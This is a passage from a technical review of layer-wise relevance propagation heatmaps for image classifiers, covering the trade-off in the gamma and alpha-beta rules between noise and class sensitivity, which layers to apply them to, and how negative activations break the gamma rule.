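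Restricting the rules to early layers limits the loss of class information to small regions of the image but doesn't eliminate it. Maess and colleagues, who acknowledge the collapse to rank one, used the gamma rule in only the first three blocks of VGG-16, and class sensitivity still fell as gamma increased.

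## Whether a smoother heatmap is a better explanation

Rules that favor positive contributions make heatmaps smoother and less sensitive to the class. Removing the speckle brings a heatmap closer to what the network does if the speckle comes from the way the method splits relevance, but if the network really responds to scattered pixels, the smoother heatmap hides that response. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which draws similar pixel maps for training images, describes it as unresolved whether the noise encodes real features of the model or results from the limits of the method.

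### The case that the speckle belongs to the model

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that speckle in the gradient reflects the network itself. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and a network built from ReLUs can change its output sharply in response to a few pixels. They measure how fine-grained a heatmap is by breaking it down into waves and averaging the frequencies, weighted by each wave's power. Fine speckle has a high average frequency.

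They then trained convolutional networks that differed only in the activation function, either a ReLU or a rounded version of it. They used four sets of images and ten random starting points for each. The closer the activation function was to a true ReLU, the higher the average frequency of the gradient. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was 0.390 for the ReLU network and 0.202 for a rounded one. Both explanations used the plain gradient, so the difference must come from the networks.

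On this view, a smoothed heatmap explains a different network. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, which in effect gives the gradient of a blurred version of the network's function. Mehrpanah and colleagues define an "explanation gap" as the squared distance between the gradients of the original function and its smoothed substitute, summed over the data. They count LRP and methods that delete negative gradients among those that create such substitutes.

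The substitute is usually not available, so they estimate the gap from the change in average frequency. For the ReLU network above, guided backpropagation lowered the frequency from 0.390 to 0.300. LRP left it nearly unchanged at 0.394, which suggests that the LRP rule used was close to the basic one, so we can probably learn little about positive weighting from this result. Their argument still applies to the gamma rule, because that rule changes the weights before it splits the relevance.

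The plain gradient has a gap of zero by construction, so the definition of the gap assumes that the gradient is the correct explanation. But a gradient exaggerates fine detail, because differentiation multiplies the amplitude of each wave by its frequency. In the function f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x), for example, the ripple changes the output by at most 0.01, but it makes the slope, 1 + 10·cos(1000x), swing between −9 and 11.

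An explanation of how the output reacts to a tiny change in x has to include the ripple, but an explanation of why the output is about 3 and not 0 can leave it out. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* takes the second approach and describes abrupt changes in the gradient as often meaningless when the pictures look the same to a person and the model classifies them the same way.

Both sides therefore accept that the ripples are part of the function. They disagree about whether an explanation of a score should include detail that barely changes the score. Averaging over nearby inputs removes the ripple in the example and keeps the slope of 1. The gamma rule instead uses a single input and reweights contributions inside the network, with no comparable guarantee that it removes only ripples.

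Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that depth had little effect on how the gradient's power falls off toward high frequencies. That is hard to reconcile with the view that depth causes the speckle, though it doesn't contradict Balduzzi and colleagues, because they compared gradients at different inputs.

### How gamma limits amplification

Maess and colleagues defend some smoothing on the grounds that an explanation shouldn't amplify whatever enters the backward pass. Their formula comes from adding the absolute values of the gamma rule's positive and negative totals. For each unit of relevance received, a neuron with cancellation ratio c_k and no bias passes down an absolute total of

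(1 + γ + c_k) / (1 + γ − c_k) = 1 + 2c_k / (1 − c_k + γ)

With γ = 0, this is the factor for the basic rule from the first section.

As under the basic rule, the neuron with the largest c_k sets the upper limit for a whole layer, and the limits of successive layers multiply.

The table shows the limits when the largest cancellation ratio in every layer is 0.9. Maess and colleagues used the gamma rule in six VGG-16 layers.

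| Gamma | Upper limit, one layer | Upper limit, six layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (basic rule) | 19 | 47 million |
| 0.04 | 13.9 | 7.1 million |
| 0.25 | 6.1 | 54,000 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 336 |
| No upper limit (z-plus) | 1 | 1 |

Raising gamma from 0 to 0.25 lowers the one-layer factor by about 13, while raising it from 0.25 to 1 lowers the factor by only another 3.5.

The rule also keeps the factor below 1 + 2/γ in any network, even if c_k comes arbitrarily close to 1. That limit is 9 for a gamma of 0.25 and 3 for a gamma of 1. A fixed limit matters because the worst neuron determines the limit under the basic rule, and the second layer of VGG-16 alone has about 3.2 million neurons. Some of them probably have inputs that cancel almost completely, which would make the basic rule's limit too large to be useful.

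These figures are still worst-case limits on the noise. They don't measure whether the remaining heatmap is right, since an evenly gray heatmap satisfies all of them.

### Measuring stability and class sensitivity together

To detect the gray heatmap, Maess and colleagues take the heatmaps of all classes for a single picture, make them the columns of a matrix, and divide each column by its sum. They compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. The largest, σ₁, is the greatest length a vector of length 1 can have after the matrix is applied to it. The next, σ₂, is the greatest length when the vector must also be at right angles to the one that gives σ₁, and so on.

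They define stability as 1/σ₁ and class sensitivity as the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, σ₁² + σ₂² + …. If only σ₁ is above zero, all the heatmaps are multiples of one pattern, which is the collapse to rank one described in the previous section. The combined score is stability times sensitivity.

The two-neuron networks from that section show how the score behaves. The table adds a third network, in which each neuron passes all its relevance to a different input.

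| Network, after five layers | σ₁ | σ₂ | Stability | Sensitivity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative fractions | 1.01 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.000 |
| Signed fractions | 18.9 | 1 | 0.05 | 18.9 | 1.001 |
| Separate inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The score is close to its minimum of 1 both for the network that loses the class and for the one that amplifies relevance, which is why an intermediate gamma can score best. However, the low score is misleading for the signed network. A viewer could easily distinguish its two heatmaps, (9.95, −8.95) and (−8.95, 9.95), but they are almost exact opposites, and the score treats opposites as a single pattern.

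The stability measure is also flawed, because it penalizes concentration as well as noise. Suppose one heatmap spreads a relevance of 1 evenly over all 50,176 pixels of a picture, and another spreads it evenly over the 100 pixels of an animal's eye. Neither contains any noise, but as vectors, the first has a length of 0.0045 and the second a length of 0.1.

Noise can also be mistaken for sensitivity. If the heatmaps of 1,000 classes were independent random patterns with a large spread, their singular values would be nearly equal, and the combined score would approach its maximum of about 31.6, the square root of 1,000. Binder and colleagues raised the same problem with the randomization tests in 2022. The score can still be informative for LRP, because LRP propagates relevance for every class through the same lower layers, so the heatmaps probably share much of their noise.

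### The best gamma depends on the measure

For ImageNet, Maess and colleagues used a pretrained VGG-16, with the gamma rule in the first three convolutional blocks and the z-B rule in the first layer. For MNIST's handwritten digits, they trained a network with six convolutional layers, deliberately deep for an easy task, and used the gamma rule in every layer except the last. They tried 11 values of gamma on the first network and 80 on the second, with 100 pictures each.

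Increasing gamma raised stability and lowered class sensitivity on both networks. On VGG-16, heatmaps with a gamma of 0.005 looked noisy but differed between classes. At 0.3 the noise was gone, but the heatmaps differed much less between classes. The combined score was highest at 0.04.

They compared this score with two older measures, pixel-flipping and entropy. For pixel-flipping, they removed the most relevant pixels, up to 5% of the picture, filled the holes from the surrounding pixels and recorded how fast the class score fell. Entropy measures how widely a heatmap spreads its absolute relevance. It equals −Σ r_i·log r_i, where r_i is pixel i's share of that relevance, and is lower when fewer pixels hold most of it.

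| Measure | Best gamma, VGG-16 on ImageNet | Best gamma, digit network |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pixel-flipping | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Entropy | 0.30 | 0.10 |

By all three measures, the best gamma is above zero but short of the z-plus end of the scale. The measures disagree on the exact value, by a factor of more than seven on ImageNet. By both pixel-flipping and entropy, 0.3 is best there, the same value Maess and colleagues use to illustrate a loss of class sensitivity.

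Pixel-flipping tracks the score of one class, so a heatmap that covers the main object well gets a good result even if it would look the same for every other class. Entropy is also computed from one heatmap at a time, and only the combined score compares classes. A user who wants to know which pixels support the network's answer can therefore use a larger gamma than one who wants to know why the network chose "zebra" over "elephant".

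The two networks also differ in how many layers use the gamma rule. The digit network uses it in nearly every layer, so a given gamma value smooths more in total, which may be why the best value by pixel-flipping is smaller there. The common setting of 0.25 is close to the pixel-flipping optimum for VGG-16, but that is weak evidence for using it in another network or in more layers.

Maess and colleagues advise caution in drawing general conclusions from any single measure. They found that entropy, which was meant to detect noise, can be low even when a heatmap is noisy. SmoothGrad with very little smoothing is unstable, yet it had low entropy because a few extremely strong noisy pixels can hold most of the relevance.

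LRP doesn't stand out on their score either. On ImageNet, the best medians were 1.24 for LRP, 1.31 for SmoothGrad and 1.26 for integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a black picture to the real one. LRP and SmoothGrad tied on pixel-flipping. On the digits, LRP and a method based on Shapley values tied for the highest combined score.

A score of 1.24 is also low in absolute terms. Its square, about 1.5, is a rough count of the independent patterns among the 1,000 heatmaps, so one pattern accounts for about 65% of the summed squares even at the best gamma. Part of this may be an artifact of the normalization, because when a class score is near zero, its heatmap sums to nearly zero, and dividing by that sum produces a huge column that can dominate σ₁.

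Another of their experiments addresses more directly whether gamma removes noise or detail. They split the heatmap for the class "paddle" into one part for each singular value. When they raised gamma from 0.04 to 0.11, more of the heatmap came from the few largest singular values, whose patterns are less noisy. The parts that shrank contained much of the speckle, but those parts also allowed heatmaps to differ between classes. At least in this example, noise and class-specific detail were in the same parts of the heatmap, so gamma could not reduce one without the other.

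### Averages of alpha-beta heatmaps

In their analysis of value bounds, Binder and colleagues studied a different kind of stability, which is how quickly an average of heatmaps settles. Users sometimes average heatmaps over many altered copies of a picture. In medical imaging, for example, they may vary the colors slightly to check that the model relies on structure and not on the stain of a tissue sample. SmoothGrad and its LRP counterpart average over copies with added noise. An average that settles after fewer copies takes less computation.

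A standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, connects this number to the range of values that a pixel's relevance can take. If the range has width w, the average of

m = w² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

heatmaps lies within t of its long-run value with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the number of copies.

For the alpha-beta rule, Binder and colleagues prove a limit on w that contains no weights. They start the backward pass with a total relevance of 1. After n layers, the width is at most 1 if beta is 0, and otherwise at most

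2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹

The corresponding limit for the gradient is a product of the weight sizes of all the layers, which can become very large.

With beta at 0, 185 copies are enough at any depth to be 95% sure that the average for a pixel is within 0.1 of its long-run value. With beta at 1, the limit on the width for five layers is 768, and the number of copies needed for the same guarantee is multiplied by the square of that limit. A shorter argument lowers the limit to 243. Each layer multiplies the total absolute relevance by at most 1 + 2β, so the width after n layers is at most (1 + 2β)ⁿ. Both limits are too large to be useful for a 50-layer network, so the comparison depends on experiments.

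Binder and colleagues used two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-V2-S, and a small image transformer, Swin-V2-Tiny. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they made two separate groups of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies, either adding Gaussian noise or changing the brightness, contrast and color. They averaged the heatmaps in each group and measured the distance between the two averages. A smaller distance means the average depends less on which altered copies were used.

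The following figures come from the version that Binder and colleagues presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in June 2026. Each figure is the median distance for a gradient method divided by the median distance for LRP, so a value above 1 favors LRP. The ranges cover all three networks and all group sizes.

| Comparison | Alteration | Ratio without normalization | Ratio with normalization |
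|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient against beta 0 | Gaussian noise | 434 to 12,004 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Gradient against beta 0 | Brightness and color | 3,597 to 249,866 | 2.0 to 4.2 |
| Gradient against beta 1 | Gaussian noise | 68 to 1,646 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Gradient against beta 1 | Brightness and color | 314 to 26,216 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Gradient times input against beta 0 | Gaussian noise | 528 to 11,561 | 5.5 to 8.2 |
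| Gradient times input against beta 0 | Brightness and color | 1,376 to 58,608 | 5.1 to 6.8 |
| Gradient times input against beta 1 | Gaussian noise | 83 to 1,586 | 2.4 to 3.5 |
| Gradient times input against beta 1 | Brightness and color | 118 to 6,192 | 2.7 to 4.3 |

The ratios in the third column are enormous mostly because LRP heatmaps and gradients are on different scales. An LRP heatmap that starts from a relevance of 1 has a total of about 1, while the size of a gradient depends on the scale of the class scores. Multiplying all the weights in the last layer by 10 would not change the order of the classes or the LRP heatmap, but the gradient and the distances based on it would grow tenfold. A viewer would not see this difference, because software scales the colors to each heatmap.

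The normalized ratios are the fairer comparison. To compute them, Binder and colleagues scale each average to length 1 before measuring the distance. Their theorem doesn't cover normalized averages, but beta 0 still does better in every comparison, and by a clear margin against gradient times input. The distance should shrink roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of copies, so a ratio of 5 means that LRP needs about 1/25 as many copies for the same accuracy.

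Beta 1 also does better than gradient times input, but it does worse than the gradient under Gaussian noise on all three networks. At a ratio of 0.5, it would need about four times as many copies to match the gradient. One likely reason is that positive and negative relevance can cancel in the average, which makes the average smaller and the remaining fluctuations relatively larger. Binder and colleagues square the gradient, so its values can't cancel this way.

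This reversal did not appear in the 2025 version of the paper, where the normalized ratios for the same comparison were between 1.0 and 2.1. The result evidently depends on how the experiment is run, so the safest reading is that beta 1 has no reliable advantage over the gradient under this kind of noise.

An average that settles quickly may still be a poor explanation. A heatmap that ignored the picture entirely, for example, would need only one copy. In a separate test on 1,000 pictures, Binder and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first and found that heatmaps became less faithful when beta was too high. Very high values of beta therefore do badly on both faithfulness and the theoretical limits.

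### When the most stable heatmap is not the most faithful

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts LRP as a game between two players who choose paths back through the network, measured several properties of the same heatmaps. It used a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and 565 ImageNet pictures with exact outlines of the objects. Sensitivity to the input, measured on 200 of these pictures, is the largest change in the heatmap after a small change in the picture. Localization is the share of relevance inside the object's outline. A lower pixel-flipping score is better.

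| Method | Sensitivity to the input | Localization | Pixel-flipping, first 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.290 | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| Alpha2-beta1 | 0.166 | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| Gamma rule, gamma 2 | 0.300 | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers | 0.456 | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Alpha-beta rule adapted for sharper heatmaps | 0.729 | 0.711 | 7.48 |

All the LRP variants do better than the gradient in every column. This is evidence that at least some of the gradient's speckle doesn't help show which pixels matter for the score. If the speckle marked important pixels, removing it should have hurt the pixel-flipping result.

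Among the LRP variants, however, greater stability doesn't bring greater faithfulness. Alpha2-beta1's heatmaps change least with the input, but it does worse than the gamma rule and AttnLRP on both other measures. The adapted rule, which concentrates relevance on the strongest paths through the network, puts the most relevance on the object but does worst of the four on pixel-flipping.

The paper's explanation for this last result is that a network can use evidence outside the object, such as the water around a boat. A heatmap that leaves out the water looks tidier and agrees better with a person's outline of the boat, but it hides what the network relied on. Smoothness and agreement with human outlines are therefore unsafe guides for finding faults in a model.

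The gamma of 2 in this table came from a search for the best localization, and a search for faithfulness could have produced a different value. It is also far above the 0.04 that did best on VGG-16 by the combined score. The networks are too different to compare directly, but the gap is another reason not to reuse one model's gamma on another.

### Tests with a known answer

All these measures are indirect. A more decisive test requires a case where the experimenter knows the correct heatmap in advance.

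One way to test heatmaps is to control the training data. *Feature salience* (2026) reports experiments with watermarks and image lightness. Some models learned from images in which the watermark correlated with the class, some from images in which it carried no information, and some from images without a watermark. The methods tested included the ε-rule and the alpha-beta rule. The paper concludes that heatmaps reflect how conspicuous a feature is more than how informative it is for the task.

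A smooth heatmap could make this problem worse, since a clean red patch over a watermark looks like strong evidence that the model relies on the watermark. But the training data doesn't fully determine which heatmap is correct. A network may respond to a watermark even if its training data gave it no reason to, and then a heatmap that marks the watermark is correct.

The same limitation applies to data from a system with known equations. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses LRP to check whether a network relies on the variables that physics suggests. If the heatmap disagrees with the physics, either the explanation or the network could be wrong.

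Building the network by hand avoids this ambiguity. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides pairs of small models and datasets for which the correct attributions follow from a formula. The experimenter knows every weight, so an error can only come from the explanation method. The correct attributions still depend on a convention, the choice of baseline input, because the formulas measure each input's effect relative to that baseline.

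Settling the dispute about speckle would take two such networks, one whose score depends on fine detail and one whose score barely does. The first could base its score on a checkerboard of single pixels, half of them with negative weights, so that the correct heatmap is a fine pattern of red and blue. The second could base its score on a broad shape and add ripples that change the slope a great deal but the score by less than 1%. A setting of gamma that preserved the checkerboard and suppressed the ripples would be removing noise. If it suppressed both, the smoother heatmap would leave out detail that the first network uses.

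## Whether early layers need these rules more than late ones

Users of the gamma rule must choose which layers to apply it to, as well as a value for gamma. Composites usually apply rules that favor positive contributions only in layers near the input. This arrangement comes from work on convolutional networks, mainly VGG-16, and people who explain other kinds of network often arrange the rules differently.

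### The argument from convolutional networks

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the chapter in which Montavon and his co-authors introduced the gamma rule, recommends choosing the rule layer by layer. An early convolutional layer applies the same small filters at many positions and has many layers above it. Exact contributions therefore vary from pixel to pixel in ways that have little to do with the object. A rule that spreads relevance over a whole feature, such as an edge or a patch of fur, gives a more readable heatmap. In late layers, the rule has to distinguish between classes.

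A row of identical neurons shows how a shared filter can produce such variation. Suppose every activation in the row is 1, and each neuron in the next layer up reads three neighboring inputs with weights of 1, 2 and −2. The inputs sum to 1, so the activations are also 1 in that layer and in any number of layers built the same way above it. Now let the relevance at the top alternate between 1.1 and 0.9 along the row. Going down, each layer multiplies this ripple by a fixed factor that depends on the rule.

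| Rule | Factor per layer | Relevance after three layers alternates between |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 3 | 3.7 and −1.7 |
| Gamma 0.25 | 1.86 | 1.64 and 0.36 |
| Gamma 1 | 1 | 1.1 and 0.9 |
| Z-plus | 1/3 | 1.004 and 0.996 |

The average stays at 1 because all these rules conserve relevance. The basic rule turns a slight unevenness into red and blue stripes, while z-plus averages it away. Z-plus would also average away unevenness that reflected real evidence. In a convolutional layer, however, neighboring positions usually belong to the same object, so the averaging mostly removes fine detail within that object.

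In a fully connected layer, which has no neighboring positions to average over, z-plus mixes evidence for different classes. For example, the two neurons from the discussion of class sensitivity have contributions of +4, +2 and −5 for one class and +4, −5 and +2 for the other. Suppose their three inputs lie at separate places in the picture, and each receives contributions of +3 and −2 from two pixels of its own. Each class starts with a relevance of 1.

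| Rule in the late layer | Rule in the early layer | Total absolute relevance at the pixels | Difference between classes, divided by that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Basic | 55 | 0.64 |
| Basic | Z-plus | 11 | 0.64 |
| Z-plus | Basic | 5 | 0.33 |
| Z-plus | Z-plus | 1 | 0.33 |

Z-plus in the early layer cuts the total to a fifth and leaves the contrast between the classes unchanged. In the late layer, it cuts the total even more and also reduces the contrast by about half. The early layer keeps its contrast only because its three neurons share no pixels. In a real network, many filters cover the same pixels, so z-plus reduces contrast somewhat in early layers too.

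The late layer gains more in this example because of stronger cancellation among its inputs, not its position. The limits on amplification multiply across layers, so halving a late layer's factor lowers the overall limit exactly as much as halving an early layer's. Unless early layers have more cancellation, the case for starting with them therefore depends on how much the smoothing harms the explanation there.

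### One rule or several in VGG-16

Montavon's tutorial gives a complete composite for the castle photograph. It divides the 16 layers with weights into four groups.

| Layers of VGG-16 | Rule |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | Z-B rule, for pixel values |
| Convolutional layers 2 to 7 | Gamma rule, gamma 0.25 |
| Convolutional layers 8 to 13 | ε-rule |
| Three fully connected layers | Basic rule |

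In the third group, ε is a quarter of the root mean square of the layer's input sums. A neuron whose input sum has that root-mean-square magnitude passes down 80% of its relevance, while one with a tenth of that magnitude passes down only 29%. The ε-rule thus reduces the relevance passed down by weakly active neurons in the middle of the network, and it treats positive and negative contributions alike.

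The castle picture also shows why the signed rules are useful near the output. VGG-16 gave "street sign" a score of 7.10 and "traffic light" 7.06, so it clearly responded to the traffic sign. The composite still marks the sign in blue. With z-plus in every layer above the first, no pixel could have been blue, so the sign would have shown up as support for "castle" or not at all.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared uniform rules with composites on their picture of a cat and a dog, again with VGG-16. With alpha1-beta0 in every layer, the heatmaps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" marked the same areas. With alpha1-beta0 in only the convolutional layers and a small ε in the fully connected ones, the heatmaps distinguished the two animals.

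They then replaced the rule for the convolutional layers with the flat rule, which gives every input of a neuron the same share and ignores both activations and weights. Using the flat rule in the three lowest convolutional layers made the heatmaps coarser. Using it in the whole convolutional stack left only a blurred patch, but the patch for each class was still in the right region. Since the convolutional weights then had no effect on how relevance spread below the fully connected layers, cat and dog must already have been separated before relevance reached the convolutional layers. At least in this picture, the rule used in the late layers determined which animal the heatmap marked, and the rule used in the early layers determined how much detail it showed.

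### Measured localization, and alpha 1 against alpha 2

Kohlbrenner and colleagues also measured this on two large image collections. They tested VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which have one labeled class each. They tested CaffeNet, a shallower network, on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC 2007, many of which show several classes. For Pascal VOC, they computed a separate heatmap for each class in an image, about 15,000 in all.

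Their measure is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the box around the named object. The weighted version multiplies this share by the area of the picture divided by the area of the box, so small objects count for more and an evenly colored heatmap scores 1. The measure makes sense only if the networks rely on the object. They tested this and found that covering the object with the mean color lowered the class score more than covering everything else did, especially when the object was small.

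| Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Basic | 2.128 | 1.347 |
| Alpha1-beta0 | Alpha1-beta0 | 1.486 | 1.609 |
| Alpha2-beta1 | Alpha2-beta1 | 1.843 | 1.702 |
| Alpha1-beta0 | Small ε | 2.664 | 1.704 |
| Alpha2-beta1 | Small ε | 2.475 | 1.797 |
| Alpha1-beta0, flat rule in the first | Small ε | 2.598 | 1.704 |
| Alpha2-beta1, flat rule in the first | Small ε | 2.716 | 1.902 |

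In the published ImageNet results, 1.797 and 1.702 are both labeled as uniform alpha2-beta1. The 1.797 probably belongs to the composite, which otherwise has no entry.

A small ε gives practically the same results as the basic rule, so comparing the rows isolates the effect of the rule used in each type of layer fairly well. Changing only the convolutional layers from the basic rule to alpha1-beta0 raises the score by 0.54 on Pascal VOC and 0.36 on ImageNet. Changing only the fully connected layers from alpha1-beta0 to a small ε raises it by 1.18 on Pascal VOC but by less than 0.10 on ImageNet.

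Both patterns fit the argument. Pascal VOC pictures often contain a second class, so a heatmap that marks every object scores lower. On ImageNet, this mistake seldom lowers the score, and the noise that the basic rule produces in a deeper network lowers it more. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also attribute the basic rule's poor ImageNet result to depth.

The choice of alpha matters less. On ImageNet, alpha2-beta1 in the convolutional layers beats alpha1-beta0 by 0.20 with the flat rule in the first layer and by about 0.09 without it. On Pascal VOC, alpha2-beta1 leads by 0.12 with the flat rule, but alpha1-beta0 leads by 0.19 without it. Including a negative share in the convolutional layers therefore doesn't consistently harm localization, and these results don't support dropping negative evidence there altogether.

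The ImageNet advantage is also limited to small objects. Without the weighting, 69.9% of the positive relevance falls inside the box under uniform alpha1-beta0 and 69.0% under the composite with alpha1-beta0. An evenly colored heatmap would reach 54.7%, because most ImageNet objects are large.

The experiment cannot show how far up the network the positive rules should reach. Its composites use alpha-beta in every convolutional layer, whereas Montavon's gamma stops after the seventh of 13. In both networks the last layers are also the fully connected ones, so any benefit from treating them differently could come from their position or their type.

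### Gamma throughout vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Its layers alternate between attention, which moves information between patches, and linear layers, which process each patch separately. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives propagation rules for attention. To remove noise from the heatmaps of vision transformers, it uses the gamma rule in the linear and convolutional layers, without switching to another rule in later layers.

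Newer work still uses the gamma rule. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extended relevance propagation to transformers that reduce image resolution in stages. Some of these models merge four neighboring patches into one between stages, and some include convolutions. They used a gamma of 0.25 for all models and wrote that heatmaps with a gamma of 0 are noisy at the pixel level.

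EfficientViT, a hybrid with a deep stack of convolutional layers, was the one exception, and its settings go against the usual advice. Gamma was lowered to 0.05 in the convolutional layers and kept at 0.25 in the linear ones. If convolutions simply needed more smoothing than other layers, they should have the higher gamma. A likely reason is that the effect of gamma accumulates, so a long stack needs less of it in each layer.

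Part of the original argument carries over well to transformers. At every depth, a linear layer in a transformer applies the same weights to every patch, much as a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position. If exact contributions are hard to interpret because of shared weights and long stacks of layers, then the whole transformer resembles the lower part of VGG-16, and using gamma throughout is consistent with the original argument.

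The other part, about keeping classes apart near the output, fits less easily. Transformers have some protection that VGG-16 lacks, because skip connections carry each patch's numbers past every attention and linear block unchanged, and relevance returning along them bypasses the gamma rule. In the earlier two-neuron network with non-negative fractions, each layer shrank the difference between two classes to 0.3 of its size, leaving 0.0024 after five layers. If half of the relevance skipped each layer, the factor would be 0.65 and 0.12 would remain; if nine tenths skipped, 0.70 would remain. These shares are made up, and real ones vary from block to block, but they show how a rule that erases the difference between classes in one design could be tolerable in another.

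The published scores are weak evidence that gamma belongs in every layer. Nishankar and colleagues report that their method puts the strongest pixel on the object in 97% of pictures for the larger EfficientViT, compared with 55% for Grad-CAM, a popular method based on late feature maps. But they also found that a fixed blob in the middle of the picture does very well on this test, because the objects are large and centered. The scores are even weaker evidence of whether heatmaps for two classes differ.

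The paper acknowledges that localization depends on gamma in all its models and that the theory doesn't determine gamma's value. It suggests a schedule that adapts gamma to each layer as a next step. Transformers complicate this further because their activations can be negative.

### Networks whose inputs are not pixels

The readability argument depends on single inputs meaning little and groups of them forming a feature, which is true of pixels but not of words. Samek and colleagues note that the ε-rule, which does not favor positive contributions, worked well on a convolutional network that classifies texts.

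*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* reverses the usual order, applying the gamma rule or alpha1-beta0 only in the penultimate layer, near the output, and the ε-rule everywhere else. Its network has three fully connected hidden layers with 128, 64 and 64 ReLU neurons, and forecasts the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model of convection, from their current values.

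This result hardly counts against the idea that early layers need these rules more. The model has three inputs, each a physical quantity, so there is no speckle to remove and no group of pixels to keep together. It also has no competing classes for a late rule to confuse. The comparison was meant to show how the rules differ, and it gives no evidence that the penultimate layer is the best place for gamma. The experimenters do warn that favoring positive contributions can distort the balance of opposing effects, and favoring them in a single late layer was enough to visibly shift the pattern of importance.

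Regression doesn't require the reversed order. For electricity price forecasts, Bley and colleagues chose gamma values that follow the VGG-16 pattern, with the larger one in the convolutional layers. Montavon's tutorial uses the same pattern in a digit classifier without convolutions, applying gamma in a lower layer, ε above it and the basic rule at the top.

These cases narrow the argument of the 2019 chapter without refuting it. Its advice about late layers has good support for networks that end in fully connected layers and have no skip connections. Its advice about early layers depends on the inputs being too small to interpret one by one. In VGG-16 these conditions happen to coincide with depth, so "early" and "late" were convenient names for them.

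### An experiment that would decide

Much of this uncertainty exists because few people have studied the question. Pahde (2023), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, describes the search for the best parameters of explanation methods as "barely researched and often neglected". Existing comparisons either change the rule in a large block of layers at once or vary gamma without changing which layers use it.

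A direct test would use the basic rule in every layer of a trained network except a window of, say, three neighboring layers, which would use gamma. The experimenter would move the window from the input to the output and measure noise and class sensitivity at each position. Images that show two known classes would be the most useful, because the heatmaps for the two classes should differ.

The effect of a given gamma depends on how much a layer's inputs cancel. With gamma fixed at 0.25, applying the gamma rule in a late window of layers might look harmful only because inputs cancel more there. The experimenter should therefore also run a version in which gamma varies with position so that each window reduces the total absolute relevance by the same factor. Any remaining difference in class sensitivity would then be due to where the rule was applied.

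Depth and layer type change together in VGG-16, so a plain vision transformer, which repeats the same kind of block throughout, is a better test of the effect of depth alone. Comparing two convolutional networks that differ only in their skip connections would show whether those connections help keep relevance maps specific to the class.

If the original argument holds in general, class sensitivity should fall further in all these networks as the window moves to later layers. If it falls only when the window reaches VGG-16's fully connected layers and stays nearly level in the transformer, then the advice to restrict gamma to early layers amounts to advice against using it in fully connected layers.

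## What to do when activations are negative

The gamma rule is meant to strengthen positive contributions. Its simple form multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ, which is equivalent only if no activation is negative. The rule also requires every neuron with relevance to have a positive input sum, which keeps the denominator away from zero. ReLU layers always meet this condition because inactive neurons receive no relevance.

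Negative values are common elsewhere. People often subtract the mean from raw inputs, which makes roughly half of them negative. A leaky ReLU multiplies a negative input sum by a small slope instead of replacing it with zero. The GELU, common in transformers, turns input sums of −1 and −2 into activations of −0.16 and −0.05. Transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from each patch's values, so linear layers receive many negative activations. Even ResNet-50, which uses ReLUs, has convolutions with no activation function directly after them, and neurons in those layers can have a negative input sum and still carry relevance.

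### A positive weight can strengthen the wrong input

If a neuron's inputs have activations of 2, −3 and −1 and weights of 1, −1 and 4, their contributions are +2, +3 and −4, which sum to 1. The input with the largest positive weight is the only one that lowers the sum.

| Rule | Strengthened contributions | Their sum | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 2, 3, −4 | 1 | 2, 3, −4 |
| Gamma 0.25 on weights | 2.5, 3, −5 | 0.5 | 5, 6, −10 |
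| Gamma 1 on weights | 4, 3, −8 | −1 | −4, −3, 8 |
| Gamma 0.25 on contributions | 2.5, 3.75, −4 | 2.25 | 1.11, 1.67, −1.78 |
| Gamma 1 on contributions | 4, 6, −4 | 6 | 0.67, 1, −0.67 |

With γ = 0.25, the simple rule strengthens the −4 and leaves the +3 unchanged. The denominator shrinks and every share at least doubles in magnitude, the opposite of gamma's purpose. At γ = 0.5, the contributions become 3, 3 and −6, which sum to zero, so the rule divides by zero. At γ = 1, every share has the wrong sign.

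An easy fix is to apply gamma to the contributions themselves, replacing a_j w_jk with a_j w_jk + γ·(a_j w_jk)⁺. Maess et al. and Binder et al. both write the rule this way. It is identical to the original rule when activations are non-negative, and it works as intended for this neuron because the input sum is positive.

### A denominator that crosses zero

The repair isn't enough if the input sum is negative. Leaving biases aside again, the contribution-based rule divides by (1 + γ)p_k − |n_k|. If |n_k| is larger than p_k, this divisor is negative at γ = 0, zero at γ = c_k − 1, and positive for larger γ. Here c_k is the cancellation ratio |n_k|/p_k, which can now exceed 1.

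If a neuron has contributions of +1, −2 and −1, then p_k is 1, |n_k| is 3, and the denominator is zero at γ = 2.

| Gamma | Denominator | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (basic rule) | −2 | −0.5, 1, 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −2, 2, 1 |
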